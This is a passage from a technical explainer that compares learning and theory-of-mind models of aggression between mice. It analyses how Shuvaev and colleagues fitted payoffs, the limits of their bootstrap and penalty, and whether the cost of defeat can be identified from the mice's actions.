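The two models also differ in what the mouse learns from an opponent's attack. According to the preprint, a 0-ToM agent uses both outcomes and the opponent's actions to revise its beliefs about strength. An attack is therefore evidence that the opponent is strong, so a 0-ToM mouse can become less confident of winning even if it only ever defends. In the 1-ToM model, an attack changes only what the mouse thinks its opponent believes.

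The shared beliefs model is a version of 0-ToM in which both animals have the same beliefs. Their win beliefs must then add up to 1, so they cannot both be optimistic. The model therefore cannot represent the two 28 g mice with win beliefs of 0.64 each.

Shuvaev and colleagues cite *Theory of Mind* (Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau, 2014) for their baseline models, but these labels mean something different in that paper. There, a 0-ToM agent learns how often its opponent makes each choice. A 1-ToM agent assumes that it faces such a learner and tries to work out what the learner currently expects.

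In their simulations of hide and seek, a zero-sum game, the 1-ToM agent predicted the 0-ToM agent's moves very well, while the 0-ToM agent almost always mispredicted its opponent's. In a game that rewarded coordination, both predicted each other correctly. These results do not show how Shuvaev and colleagues' models would do against each other, because their 0-ToM agent reasons from strength instead of counting its opponent's past moves.

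### Two ways to freeze the beliefs

The first static model sets ε to zero and leaves each mouse with its initial, weight-based beliefs. A mouse's probability of attack then depends only on its own weight and its opponent's. The two-hypothesis agent would attack with probability 0.27 in every fight, whatever happened in earlier ones.

The second static model runs the updating model to the end of the record, takes the final beliefs, and applies them from the first day. If the two-hypothesis agent fought once and lost, this model would give it a 0.05 probability of attacking in that same fight.

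No real animal could behave like this, because the final beliefs depend on fights that have not happened yet, but the model is useful for testing another explanation of the updating model's success. The mice may have known their strengths all along, and the updating model may do well only because it ends up with a better estimate of those strengths than body weight provides. If so, the final beliefs should predict the early fights at least as well as the changing beliefs do.

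The check is imperfect for mice whose results changed over time. A mouse that lost for 20 days and then beat another loser on days 21 and 22 ends with a higher opinion of itself than it had the day before, and the model applies that final opinion to day 1 as well.

### Tracking only the chance of winning

The Hawk-Dove models have a simpler Bayesian scheme, in which the animal does not estimate anyone's strength. In Hall and colleagues' version, it keeps a count of its victories and defeats against one opponent. To these it adds some imaginary fights that represent its initial belief. With one imaginary victory and one imaginary defeat, the average estimate of its chance of winning is

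(victories + 1)/(fights + 2)

The belief is a beta distribution. The estimate is 1/2 before the first fight, 1/3 after one defeat and 1/12 after ten. It stays the same if either animal declines to fight.

Extra imaginary victories make an animal optimistic. Suppose its opponent is certain to attack, and the animal attacks only while its estimated chance of winning is at least 0.625, the threshold when A = 3 and α = 0.5. If it starts with one imaginary victory and one imaginary defeat, it never attacks. If it starts with four more imaginary victories, it gives up after three straight defeats, and with twelve more it gives up after seven.

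Under another of their rules, which does not need optimism, the animal keeps attacking until it is, say, 95% confident that its chance of winning is below the threshold. If it starts from one imaginary victory and one imaginary defeat, reaching that confidence also takes three straight defeats.

Hall and colleagues suggest that optimism can help because it stops a strong animal from giving up after an unlucky defeat. It also leads weak animals into some avoidable defeats. In their simulations, animals that acted on their average estimate without optimism did worse than most other learners. When defeat was very harmful, the most aggressive learners also did worse than some more moderate ones.

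Grewal and colleagues have the animal estimate the difference in fighting ability, z, on a scale from −1 to 1. Its chance of winning is (1 + z)/2. The initial belief is a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1. After each fight, the animal takes the most likely value of z as its new estimate.

This makes the animal very slow to change its estimate. If it starts by thinking the two are equal, ten straight defeats lower its estimated chance of winning only to 0.45, compared with 0.08 in Hall and colleagues' scheme. Both schemes are Bayesian, so the difference comes entirely from how confident the animal was at the start.

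The animal's behaviour also lags behind its beliefs. At first it always attacks. After each round, it moves its probability of attack a tenth of the way towards 1 if it expects a fight to leave it better off, or towards 0 if it expects a fight to leave it worse off. Once it expects fights to leave it worse off, its probability of attack still takes seven rounds to fall from 1 to below a half.

In the simulations that Grewal and colleagues show, both animals start with the same estimate and learn from the same fights, so their estimates always agree. This makes their beliefs shared in Shuvaev and colleagues' sense.

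### Learning from payoffs without beliefs

In the Rescorla-Wagner model, a standard model of learning from reward, the agent has no beliefs about strength or about its opponent. It has one number for attacking and one for defending, which represent the payoff it expects from each. After every encounter, it adjusts the number for the action it took:

new value = old value + ε × (payoff − old value)

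The softmax formula then turns the difference between the two values into a probability of attack. Both values start at zero in the preprint, but in the published version they start at an agent's expected payoffs against opponents that follow the equilibrium policy.

If the values start at the two-hypothesis agent's expected payoffs, −1 for attacking and −0.5 for defending, the probability of attack is again 0.27. With ε = 0.8, a defeat lowers the value of attacking from −1 to −2.6 and the probability of attack to 0.015. The two-hypothesis agent would approach this probability only after a long series of defeats.

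In the two-hypothesis model, ε is a share of a Bayesian revision, while in the Rescorla-Wagner model it is a share of the gap between the expected and the actual payoff. If the Rescorla-Wagner agent has a learning rate of 0.512, both agents attack with probability 0.05 after a defeat and 0.74 after a victory, so they can't be told apart after one fight. In the published comparison on mice, too, neither model did significantly better than the other.

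Devaine and colleagues give a reason that learning from payoffs can look like learning about an opponent. In their games, the value of each action depends linearly on how often the opponent makes each choice, so an agent that tracks values indirectly tracks its opponent's choices. In their competitive game, agents that tried to infer what kind of opponent they faced tended to mistake reward learners for 0-ToM agents.

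### How the predictions differ

Most of these models agree that a defeat makes an animal less likely to attack. They differ more after a change of opponent or a long losing run:

| Model | After a defeat when both attack | Against a stranger | After many such defeats, then one victory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen initial beliefs | No change | Depends only on the two weights | No change |
| Frozen final beliefs | No change, since the model has already counted the defeat | Same self-estimate as on day 1 | No change |
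| Updating beliefs about strength (0-ToM or 1-ToM) | Attacks less | Recovers part of its confidence | Hardly recovers |
| Hall and colleagues | Attacks less, at once or after several defeats | Starts afresh | Hardly recovers |
| Grewal and colleagues | Little change at first | Starts afresh | Hardly recovers |
| Rescorla-Wagner | Attacks less | No recovery | Recovers strongly |

The entries for strangers in the two Hawk-Dove models are an extension, because both models cover only a single pair of animals. In both, the animal learns its chance of beating one particular opponent, so the natural assumption is that it starts learning again with the next one.

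In Shuvaev and colleagues' model, a mouse keeps its estimate of its own strength when it meets a new opponent, but it has to estimate the stranger's strength from body weight. Suppose the 28 g mouse from earlier, with a win belief of 0.64, loses a fight in which both mice attack. A full Bayesian revision lowers its estimate of itself by about 1.3 steps and raises its estimate of the opponent by about 2.4, because it was less certain about the opponent. Its win belief falls to about 0.2 against the same opponent, but only to about 0.5 against a stranger of the same weight. Even after three straight defeats by the first opponent, its win belief against the stranger would be about 0.4.

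The real losers kept defending against strangers from day 4 to day 20 instead of recovering in this way. The invented weights may exaggerate the problem, but the mechanism does not depend on them. The less a mouse knows about its opponent, the more it will attribute a defeat to the opponent's strength, and the less it will lower its estimate of its own strength. Shuvaev and colleagues left these days out of the likelihood, so the fit does not penalize the model for getting them wrong.

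The Rescorla-Wagner model explains the persistent losers more easily. It assigns values to actions regardless of the opponent, so a mouse that has learned not to attack will also avoid attacking strangers. The low value of attacking doesn't change as long as the mouse keeps defending.

Another possible explanation, which none of these models includes, is that losers recognise experienced winners. Shuvaev and colleagues cite earlier observations that mice anticipate what an aggressive or defeated opponent will do. If a loser could tell from a stranger's smell or manner that the stranger had won many fights, the loser would have good reason to defend, even if it judged its own strength fairly. A model in which mice judge strangers only by their weight leaves this out.

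The two kinds of learner differ most clearly after a win that follows a run of losses. The two-hypothesis agent and the Rescorla-Wagner agent with a learning rate of 0.512 behave identically after one fight. But if both attack and lose four times, then attack and win, the two-hypothesis agent attacks next time with probability only 0.02, because it is so sure that it is weaker that it treats the win as luck. The Rescorla-Wagner agent adjusts its estimate by the same proportion however many losses came before, and attacks with probability 0.31.

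## Fitting the payoffs and testing the fit on simulated agents

An observer can fit any of these models by searching for the parameter values that make the recorded actions most probable. The 1-ToM model has seven parameters: the cost of defeat A, the cost of defence α, the choice sharpness βa, the outcome confidence βo, the learning rate ε, and the uncertainties σ1 and σ2 in a mouse's estimates of its own and its opponent's strength.

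### The fitting procedure

Shuvaev and colleagues fitted the model to the 88 mice that took part for 22 days. Their procedure has these steps:

1. Choose trial values for the seven parameters.
2. Work out the equilibrium policy for every pair of strengths, and build each mouse's initial beliefs from the body weights.
3. Use the beliefs a mouse holds before an encounter to predict its action in that encounter.
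4. Take minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the action the mouse actually took.
5. Update the beliefs using what really happened, then go on to the next encounter.
6. Add up the results of step 4 over all mice and all scored days. This is the negative log-likelihood, or NLL.
7. Add a penalty that grows with the size of the parameters.
8. Change the trial values and start again from step 2, until the total stops falling.
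9. Repeat the whole search 100 times. Each time, score a random selection of the days, drawn with repetition, so that some days count more than once and others not at all. The spread of the 100 answers gives the error of each estimate. Statisticians call this a bootstrap.

The prediction has to come before the update. Otherwise the model could use a defeat to predict the very attack that led to it.

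For any set of trial values, each mouse has only one possible sequence of beliefs, because the observer knows the weights, actions and outcomes that determine it. Many methods for hidden variables have to average over every path the variable might have taken. Shuvaev and colleagues count it as an advantage that their approach avoids this computation. Avoiding it depends on the assumption that a mouse's first beliefs follow exactly from the weights.

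The search in step 8 used fminsearch, a standard Matlab routine. It compares the total at a few nearby points and moves away from the worst one, so it does not need the total's slope. That suits this model, because the equilibrium policy changes in jumps. With α = 3, for instance, the calculated probability that two equally strong animals attack each other jumps from 0.5 to 1 when A falls below 7.

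However, such a search stops at the first low point it cannot escape, even if there is a lower one elsewhere, so Shuvaev and colleagues describe their estimates as a local minimum. Starting the search from many places would help, but it would be slow because their 1-ToM models took up to three hours to converge, compared with two minutes for the 0-ToM models.

### Scoring three encounters by hand

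Suppose the two-hypothesis agent meets an opponent that always attacks. In the first encounter it attacks and loses, and in the next two it defends. Its beliefs do not change after it defends. With the payoffs and learning rate from the previous section, the scores are:

| Encounter | What the agent did | Static model | Updating model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Attacked and lost | probability 0.27, 1.313 nats | probability 0.27, 1.313 nats |
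| 2 | Defended | probability 0.73, 0.313 nats | probability 0.95, 0.046 nats |
| 3 | Defended | probability 0.73, 0.313 nats | probability 0.95, 0.046 nats |
| Total | | 1.94 nats | 1.41 nats |

A model that gave every action a probability of one half would score 2.08 nats, so the static model is only slightly better than chance. The two models differ by 0.53 nats, so the record is about 1.7 times as probable under the updating model as under the static one. The whole difference comes from the two defences, because both models assign the same probabilities until the first defeat.

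These scores use the agent's true cost of defeat, A = 3. If an observer knew everything except A, the updating model would fit best at A = 2.04 (NLL 1.08) and the static model at A = 2.69 (NLL 1.91). Both estimates are too low because the agent happened to attack in the first encounter, which it does only 27% of the time, and a lower A makes that attack more likely. An observer needs many more than three actions to average out this kind of luck.

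### Why only five days counted

Shuvaev and colleagues ran the beliefs forward through all 22 days, but scored only the actions on days 1 to 3 and days 21 and 22. On days 4 to 20, winners always faced losers and the results were predictable. The NLL plotted against σ1 and σ2 had a plateau when they scored every day and a local minimum when they scored only those five days. A and α do not vary in these plots, so they do not show whether the choice of days helps determine the costs.

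The paper's explanation is that the predetermined results made the NLL less sensitive to the parameters. This is probably incomplete. The NLL is a sum over days, so if days 4 to 20 contributed about the same amount whatever the parameters were, including them would raise the whole surface by a constant and leave the minimum in place. The minimum would disappear only if the extra days were fitted better by different parameter values, or if the dip were too shallow to see against a much larger total.

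Repeated actions can change which values fit best. Suppose the two-hypothesis agent, after its defeat and two defences, defends another 17 times. Each defence is easier to explain if defeat is worse for the agent, so the best-fitting A in the updating model rises from 2.04 to 3.34. This rise would be informative if the agent chose afresh each day based on its beliefs. If it defended out of habit, or because it recognised experienced winners, an observer would wrongly conclude that defeat was worse for it.

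So there is a good case for leaving these days out. But they contain 1,496 of the 1,936 actions in the 22-day group, and the model explains them poorly, since it predicts that losers should regain some confidence when they meet strangers. It would be useful to estimate the costs with and without them. A large difference would suggest that the model is wrong about how mice behave after a long run of victories or defeats.

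### Actions, or actions and outcomes?

The paper's main formula for the likelihood sums the log-probabilities of both the actions and the outcomes, but the algorithm in its appendix sums only those of the actions.

Scoring the outcome can make a difference when both animals attack, but not when only one does, because the rules of the game then fix the outcome. In the example above, the first defeat has probability 0.5 under either model, so scoring it would add 0.69 nats to both totals and leave their difference unchanged. If the agent then attacked and lost again, the second defeat would add another 0.69 nats to the static model's total but only 0.28 to the updating model's, because the updating model gives a second defeat a higher probability.

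Scoring outcomes in this way is questionable if the aim is to learn what an animal believes, because outcomes depend on the animals' actual strength and not just on the beliefs that guide their actions. An overconfident mouse, for example, attacks often and loses often. If the observer uses the mouse's own win belief to predict its results, the fit will favour beliefs more accurate than the mouse's own. Scoring both animals' outcomes also counts every fight twice, because one animal's victory is the other's defeat.

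Shuvaev and colleagues probably scored only the actions. They say their formula compares predicted action probabilities with recorded actions. They also compare their model with a Rescorla-Wagner model, which has no win belief, so it cannot predict who wins. Both versions would still be worth trying for anyone reproducing their estimates.

### The published estimates

The published fit gives these values:

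| Parameter | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Cost of defeat, A | 10 ± 1 |
| Cost of defence, α | 3 ± 1 |
| Choice sharpness, βa | 3 ± 1 |
| Outcome confidence, βo | 6 ± 1 |
| Learning rate, ε | 0.8 ± 0.2 |
| Uncertainty about own strength, σ1 | 3 ± 1 g |
| Uncertainty about opponent's strength, σ2 | 10 ± 1 g |

Taken at face value, the fitted payoffs mean that a defeat after attacking is ten times as bad for a mouse as a victory is good. Shuvaev and colleagues suggest that this is because injuries are immediate, while the benefits of winning, such as food and mating, come later and count for less. Defending against an attack is less than a third as bad as a defeat, and they think this fits earlier observations that mice try to limit physical damage.

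The estimates also imply that mice respond sharply to their beliefs. Against an opponent that is certain to attack, a mouse with these parameters attacks 5% of the time if its win belief is 0.55 and 95% of the time if it is 0.73.

The errors look small, especially for A, but the bootstrap resamples days, so they show only how the estimates would change if some days counted more than others. Most readers will want to know how the estimates would change with a different set of mice, which these errors don't measure. One mouse's actions on different days are closely related, so 88 mice with five scored actions each provide less information than 440 independent actions.

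There are also only five scored days to resample. Drawing five with replacement gives just 126 possible combinations, and about one resample in 13 contains neither day 21 nor day 22. Resampling mice instead would be easy, because the procedure computes each mouse's beliefs from the full record before scoring. The preprint, which had fewer mice, gives much lower costs, and the difference is far larger than the published errors would suggest.

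### Can the procedure recover known values?

The standard way to test a fitting procedure is to apply it to simulated agents whose parameters are known. Shuvaev and colleagues simulated the mouse experiment with parameters drawn at random from the ranges they used for the real fits. They added noise to the agents' initial beliefs, which makes the test more realistic, since real mice presumably differ in how they judge their strength from weight. They kept only the policies under which each of the two actions was chosen 30% to 70% of the time. This excluded agents that nearly always did the same thing, because an observer can learn very little from them.

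This produced 500 patterns of choices. Shuvaev and colleagues fitted the model to them and compared the reconstructed beliefs with the beliefs that the simulated agents really had:

| Model | Belief | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0-ToM | Own strength | 0.64 |
| 0-ToM | Opponent's strength | 0.87 |
| 1-ToM | Own strength | 0.73 |
| 1-ToM | Opponent's strength | 0.64 |
| 1-ToM | The two secondary beliefs | 0.34 and 0.65 |

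A correlation of 0.87 means the reconstructed beliefs account for about three quarters of the variation in the true ones, compared with only 12% for a correlation of 0.34. Secondary beliefs are probably harder to recover because they affect an agent's behaviour only through its attack expectation, and the model blurs the policy table before it calculates that expectation. This poor recovery is a weakness for a study that uses the reconstructed secondary beliefs of individual mice to look for related brain activity.

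Even the higher correlations are hard to interpret without a baseline. The observer already knows the simulated animals' weights, who attacked, and who won. An animal that has lost three fights will believe it is weak under almost any learning rate, so a fit with the wrong parameters might also reconstruct its beliefs fairly well. Reconstructing the beliefs with randomly chosen parameters would show how much lower the correlations are without a good fit. Correlation also wouldn't detect a constant error, such as every reconstructed strength being two steps too high.

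The published paper does not report whether the procedure recovered the costs. The preprint does so for one of them. There Shuvaev and colleagues simulated 300 patterns of choices and estimated the range over which the fit recovered each parameter reliably. Set beside the published estimates, the ranges are:

| Parameter | Range with reliable recovery (preprint) | Published estimate |
|---|---|---|
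| A | 0 to 10 | 10 |
| βa | 0 to 5 | 3 |
| σ1 | 0 to 4 g | 3 g |
| σ2 | 0 to 7 g | 10 g |
| ε | Less reliable, but with the right trend | 0.8 |
| α and βo | Not tested separately | 3 and 6 |

The published A is at the edge of the reliable range, and the published σ2 is outside it. The two versions of the model differ slightly, so the ranges may not apply exactly to both, but they give no strong reason to trust an estimate as high as A = 10.

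The estimate of α has even less support. According to the preprint, α and βo had "unconstrained degrees of freedom", meaning different combinations of the two fitted equally well. The preprint therefore tested only δ, which depends on both and is the largest disadvantage in strength at which an informed agent should still attack. The fit recovered δ precisely, but δ is zero for most values of α and βo, so knowing it barely narrows down the cost of defence.

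All these tests also show only what the procedure can recover when the animals form beliefs and choose actions exactly as the model specifies, apart from the noise in their initial beliefs. To test the procedure beyond this case, an observer needs real players with known payoffs.

### What a penalty does when the data cannot decide

The penalty in step 7 is λ times the square root of the sum of the squared parameters. The procedure first divides each parameter by a maximum value so that grams and payoffs are comparable. To choose the weight λ, Shuvaev and colleagues tried 0, 0.1, 1 and 10 on simulated data and found that 1 gave the best reconstruction.

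This penalty is mild. If the maximum is the largest value a parameter can take, the penalty with λ = 1 is never more than √7, or about 2.6 nats, while assigning each of the 440 scored actions a probability of one half would give an NLL of 305 nats. The penalty hardly matters where the data clearly favour some values over others. But in a flat direction, where several parameters can change together with little or no change in the NLL, even a tiny penalty determines the estimate.

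The two-hypothesis agent has a direction that is exactly flat. Its opponent always attacks, so the softmax formula depends on

βa × D = βa(1 + A) × p − βa(A − α)

Even if an observer knows the agent's win belief before every encounter, the agent's actions can reveal only the two combinations βa(1 + A) and βa(A − α). These are 8 and 5 for the true values A = 3, α = 0.5 and βa = 2, but also for A = 7, α = 2 and βa = 1, and for a whole line of other values. Agents with any of these values would have the same probability of attacking as each other in every encounter, so the observer could not tell them apart with any amount of this kind of data.

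A penalised fit still gives a single answer, the point on this line with the smallest penalty. If all three parameters have the same maximum, that point is A = 2.1, α = 0.16 and βa = 2.6. If the maximum for βa is a quarter of the maximum for the costs, the point is A = 4.8, α = 1.2 and βa = 1.4. The same actions therefore give a cost of defeat of 2.1 or 4.8, depending on how the parameters are scaled, when the true value is 3. Making λ smaller does not help, because every point on the line fits the data equally well and the penalty alone still determines which one is chosen.

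The bootstrap does not reveal this problem. With a long record, every resample gives nearly the same line, and the penalty selects nearly the same point on it each time. The bootstrap errors are therefore small, even though the data don't determine where on the line the true values lie. A small error is weak evidence that the actions determine a cost, unless the observer also checks that the estimate barely changes when the penalty does. Shuvaev and colleagues do not report the maximum values they used for scaling, or how the mouse estimates vary with λ.

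The penalty still had a purpose, because without one the search could drift along the line and stop anywhere. The simulations also suggest that λ = 1 improves the estimates on average, but that average depends on the ranges from which the simulated parameters came. A penalty that favours small values works well if most of the simulated agents have small values, but the mice's values may not be small.

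### Showing the uncertainty

A Bayesian fit reports all the values that remain plausible instead of a single best one. The observer starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each set of parameter values before seeing the data, and multiplies it by the likelihood. Rescaling the product gives the posterior, which is the probability of each set of values after seeing the data. A penalised fit finds the peak of the posterior for a prior that makes large parameter values less probable, but it does not report how wide the posterior is around that peak.

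For the two-hypothesis agent, suppose the prior is uniform over values of A from 0 to 10, and over similar ranges for α and βa. After a very long record, the posterior for A is flat from 1.67 to 10. Values below 1.67 are ruled out because they would require a negative α. The middle 95% of the posterior runs from 1.9 to 9.8. If the prior allows values up to 20 instead, that interval runs from 2.1 to 19.5. An interval that widens with the prior is a clear sign that the data do not determine the parameter.

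*Reading Other Minds*, a course chapter on theory-of-mind models, shows how to fit versions of 0-ToM and 1-ToM in this way using Stan, a program for Bayesian statistics. Its checks include sensitivity to the prior, parameter recovery, and simulation-based calibration. For simulation-based calibration, the modeller repeatedly draws parameters from the prior, simulates data, and fits the model. If the fitting works, a 90% interval should contain the true value in about 90% of the simulations. The mouse study has no such check on its error bars. One would be valuable because it could show whether an estimate such as "10 ± 1" is as precise as it appears.

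A hierarchical model also lets the parameters vary between animals. Shuvaev and colleagues give every mouse the same costs, sharpness and learning rate, so two mice of the same weight can differ only because of their opponents and the results of their fights. If some mice are more afraid of defeat than others, the fit has to account for this another way, such as by a difference in what they have learned.

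Five scored actions are too few to estimate a separate cost of defeat for each mouse. A hierarchical model therefore assumes that the individual costs come from a common distribution, and estimates the average and spread of that distribution along with each mouse's cost. Suppose the costs in the population average 3 with a standard deviation of 1, and the estimate from one mouse's own record is 7 with a standard error of 2. The population variance is 1 and the error variance is 4, so the mouse's own record gets a weight of 1/(1 + 4), or one fifth, and the combined estimate is 3.8. A mouse's estimate can move further from the average when its record is more informative.

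This helps with noisy individual records but does not remove a flat direction that all the animals share. If A and α can rise together for every mouse while βa falls, the population averages are just as uncertain as the individual values. The advantage of the Bayesian approach is that its results show this uncertainty.

Bayesian fitting would be hard to apply to the 1-ToM model as it stands. It usually requires calculating the likelihood many thousands of times, and the most efficient methods, including the main one in Stan, need a likelihood that changes smoothly with the parameters. The model's likelihood does not, because the equilibrium policy jumps at some parameter values.

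A simpler check is to fix A at a series of values, such as the whole numbers from 1 to 20, and refit the other six parameters each time. Plotting the lowest NLL for each value gives a profile likelihood. The data support the published value of A if the curve has a clear minimum near 10, but not if it is nearly level from 3 to 15. At three hours per fit, the 20 fits would take at most 60 hours on a single processor.

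## What the actions leave undetermined

A longer record makes an estimate more precise only if it contains the relevant information. Some hidden quantities in the fight game are not identifiable, meaning that even unlimited data of the given kind would not determine them uniquely. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, point out that this is harmless when all the explanations that fit the data give the same answer to the observer's question. For example, if every payoff for defeat that fits a mouse's record predicts the same attacks next week, an observer who only wants to predict those attacks does not need to know which payoff is right.

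To see what a record can reveal, it helps to write out βa × D, the logarithm of the odds of attacking (the log-odds):

βa + βaα × q − βa(1 + A) × q(1 − p)

In the best case, an observer knows q and p in every encounter and can work out the three coefficients in this formula from the log-odds, then βa, α and A from the coefficients. This also requires a fixed unit for the payoffs, enough variety in q and p, and correct assumptions about how the animal forms its beliefs and makes its choices.

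### High stakes or careful choices

Doubling every payoff while halving the choice sharpness leaves behaviour unchanged, so the unit of payoff has to come from outside the data. Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025), in *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, study this problem for quantal response equilibria in zero-sum games. They describe the payoffs by a list of numbers, θ, and the noise by a temperature, τ, which is the inverse of choice sharpness. Behaviour depends only on θ/τ, so a careful player with low stakes can behave exactly like a careless player with high stakes.

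Their main theorem says when an observer can find both θ and τ. It assumes that every payoff is a weighted sum of known features, with the entries of θ as the weights, and that the observer knows the length of θ (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). The exact equilibrium probabilities then determine θ and τ uniquely if and only if two conditions hold:

- Rank condition: the equilibrium supplies as many independent linear equations as θ has entries.
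- Non-uniformity: the players do not choose all their moves equally often.

Under the rank condition, the observer can solve the equations for θ/τ. The length of θ is known, so dividing it by the length of the solution gives τ. The rank condition also ensures that payoffs that are not all zero produce some preference between moves. This rules out uniform play, which would make the solution zero and the division impossible.

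Virk and colleagues tested their method on simulated games with ten moves per player, where the temperature τ was 2 and θ had length 1. For comparison, they ran an older method that needs to be given the temperature. Its average error was 0.14 with the correct value, 0.50 with a temperature of 1, and 1.04 with a temperature of 4. The last two are very close to the errors of 0.5 and 1 that rescaling alone would produce, because halving the temperature halves every estimated payoff and doubling it doubles them.

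The new method had an error of 0.12 without being given the temperature. But it was given the true length of θ, which is the same kind of help and just as hard to obtain in practice. When Virk and colleagues supplied a wrong length, the relative sizes of the payoffs stayed accurate, but the estimated temperature was wrong by the same factor as the length.

In the fight game, setting the payoff of a victory to 1 serves the same purpose as fixing the length of θ. The theorem does not cover this game directly because the game is not zero-sum, but the scale argument needs only the softmax formula. The unknown scale does not affect the ratios between payoffs, so it can be sound to conclude that a defeat is three times as bad as a victory is good, even if nobody knows how much either matters to the mouse.

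Comparisons between animals are less safe. Suppose victory becomes twice as valuable to a mouse with A = 3, α = 0.5 and βa = 2, and nothing else changes. An observer who still sets the value of victory to 1 will estimate A = 1.5, α = 0.25 and βa = 4. The mouse will seem less afraid of defeat and more careful, when it only wants to win more. This could easily happen with the habitual winners that Smagin and colleagues described, who seemed to grow keener to fight.

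### Opponents that never vary

With the unit fixed, the rank condition can still fail. Liao and colleagues proved that the same condition is necessary and sufficient when the observer already knows the temperature. If one player has m moves and the other has n, an equilibrium supplies m + n − 2 equations. For the fight game this is two, one for each fighter's log-odds of attacking, but there are three unknowns. So even the exact attack probabilities of one pair with unchanging beliefs cannot determine A, α and βa. The observer needs encounters in which beliefs differ, and it matters how they differ:

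| Encounters on record | What unlimited data would determine |
|---|---|
| Opponent certain to defend | βa |
| Opponent certain to attack, win belief varies | βa(1 + α) and βa(1 + A) |
| Attack expectation varies, win belief stays at 0.5 | βa and A − 2α |
| Both beliefs vary independently | βa, α and A |

The second row applies to the two-hypothesis agent, whose opponent always attacks. The flat direction in that row made the agent's fitted cost of defeat depend on the penalty.

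The observer can still find the exact win belief at which the agent is indifferent between attacking and defending. This threshold, 0.625, equals 1 − (1 + α)/(1 + A), which depends only on the ratio of the two quantities that the data do determine.

The threshold also puts a lower limit on how bad a defeat is for the animal. If the threshold is t and α is not negative, A must be at least t/(1 − t). So if an animal fights a certain attacker only at better than even odds, a defeat must be worse for it than a victory is good. But there is no upper limit, and we cannot tell from the data whether defending hurts the animal more or less than a victory benefits it.

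With limited data, estimates become unreliable well before the rank condition fails. The error bounds that Virk and colleagues prove depend on how close the equations are to being redundant. In the mouse model they may be fairly close. Away from the ends of the scale, the blurred policy table keeps the attack expectation q between about 0.25 and 0.75, even for opponents that think themselves ten steps weaker or stronger. Because q stays near the middle, the record contains little to separate βa from βaα.

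### The two sets of mouse estimates

The two versions of the mouse study may show this problem in practice. In the preprint, Shuvaev and colleagues estimated a cost of defeat of 3, and in the published paper they estimated 10. The other two parameters changed as well:

| | Preprint | Published paper |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of defeat, A | 3 | 10 |
| Cost of defence, α | 0.3 | 3 |
| Choice sharpness, βa | 9 | 3 |
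| βa(1 + α) | 11.7 | 12 |
| βa(1 + A) | 36 | 33 |
| Win belief needed to attack a certain attacker | 0.675 | 0.636 |

The cost of defeat more than tripled and the cost of defence rose tenfold, but the two combinations changed by only 3% and 8%. One would expect this if the two fits had stopped at different points along nearly the same flat direction. Neither version of the paper makes this comparison.

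The two sets of estimates also predict similar behaviour towards an opponent that is certain to attack. Under either set, a mouse attacks about 1% of the time or less when its win belief is 0.5, and about 99% of the time or more when it is 0.8. The predictions differ most between these two beliefs. At 0.65, the preprint's values give a 29% chance of attack and the published values give 61%.

This evidence is only suggestive because other things besides the costs changed between the versions. The published fit used 88 mice instead of 52, left out mixed equilibria, and combined the two uncertainties about strength differently.

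The agreement is also weaker for less aggressive opponents. If a mouse thinks its opponent is as likely to attack as to defend, it needs a win belief of 0.43 under the preprint's values and 0.55 under the published ones. Such cases should be common in the model, where mice are rarely sure of an attack. A flat direction could explain part of the change in the costs, but probably not all of it.

The preprint's simulations do not favour either set of values. The published cost of defeat is at the edge of the range that the procedure recovered reliably, and the preprint's choice sharpness of 9 is far outside the reliable range for that parameter. Shuvaev and colleagues interpreted this high value as a sign that the mice were confident in their actions.

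The preprint also tested the two costs by fixing each in turn and refitting the other parameters. Fixing the cost of defeat at 1, equal to the payoff of a victory, made the record of a typical held-out mouse 2.3 times less probable. Fixing the cost of defence at zero made it 1.02 times less probable, a statistically significant but tiny difference.

Both results are consistent with a flat direction. When A is 1, the threshold for fighting an opponent that is certain to attack cannot exceed one half, whatever the values of α and βa. The poor fit therefore suggests that the mice wanted better than even odds, but it does not favour a cost of 3 over a cost of 10. When α is zero, however, the other parameters can compensate. Setting A = 2.08 and βa = 11.7 keeps the two combinations at exactly their preprint values.

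Both versions support the conclusion that a defeat is worse for a mouse than a victory is good, but they differ on how much worse. They also differ on the penalty for defence, which is less than a third of the reward for a victory in the preprint and three times that reward in the published paper. Shuvaev and colleagues describe this penalty as small in both versions. That is true relative to the penalty for defeat, but in the published paper the penalty for defence is not small relative to the reward for a victory.

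### Confident animals that dread defeat

All of this assumed that the observer knows what the animal believes. If not, beliefs and payoffs can offset each other, because p affects the log-odds only through the product (1 + A)(1 − p). This happened with the undecided and pessimistic agents in their first fight.

Before its first fight, the two-hypothesis agent with p = 0.5, A = 3 and α = 0.5 has a product of 4 × 0.5 = 2. A more confident agent with p = 0.8 and A = 9 has the same product, 10 × 0.2 = 2. Both expect a payoff of −1 from a mutual attack. If they have the same cost of defence and choice sharpness, they attack with the same probability whatever they both expect the opponent to do. Watching them against more and less aggressive opponents would not distinguish them, because q multiplies the same product in both cases.

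A series of fights can break such a tie, but does not always. Suppose the confident agent also thinks it is equally likely to be the stronger or the weaker of the pair. It thinks it would win a mutual attack with probability 0.96 if it is the stronger and 0.64 if it is the weaker, which average to its win belief of 0.8. For the original agent, these probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1.

If both agents attack and lose, each considers the defeat nine times as likely if it is the weaker (0.9 against 0.1 for the original agent, 0.36 against 0.04 for the confident one). With the same learning rate of 0.8, both therefore lower their probability of being the stronger from 0.5 to 0.18. The original agent's win belief falls to 0.24 and the confident agent's to 0.70, and the product rises to 3.02 for both. Against an opponent that is certain to attack, both now attack with probability 0.05.

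The same thing happens after every further defeat, so a record without victories cannot show whether the cost of defeat is 3 or 9. This matters in practice for a study in which many animals mostly lose.

The two agents do act differently after a victory. After winning once, the original agent attacks with probability 0.74 and the confident agent with probability 0.38. The original agent considers a victory nine times as likely if it is the stronger fighter than if it is the weaker one. The confident agent considers it only one and a half times as likely, so the confident agent learns less from winning.

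Even this depends on the observer's assumptions about how beliefs change. A third agent could update like the original one but always treat its chance of defeat as 40% of what the evidence implies. If its cost of defeat were 9, it would behave like the original after every possible sequence of victories and defeats. An observer who allows for this kind of optimism cannot determine the cost of defeat from actions at all. Shuvaev and colleagues exclude such optimism by assuming that mice base their initial beliefs on their body weights and then follow Bayes' rule. If real mice are optimistic in this way, the estimated cost of defeat will be too low.

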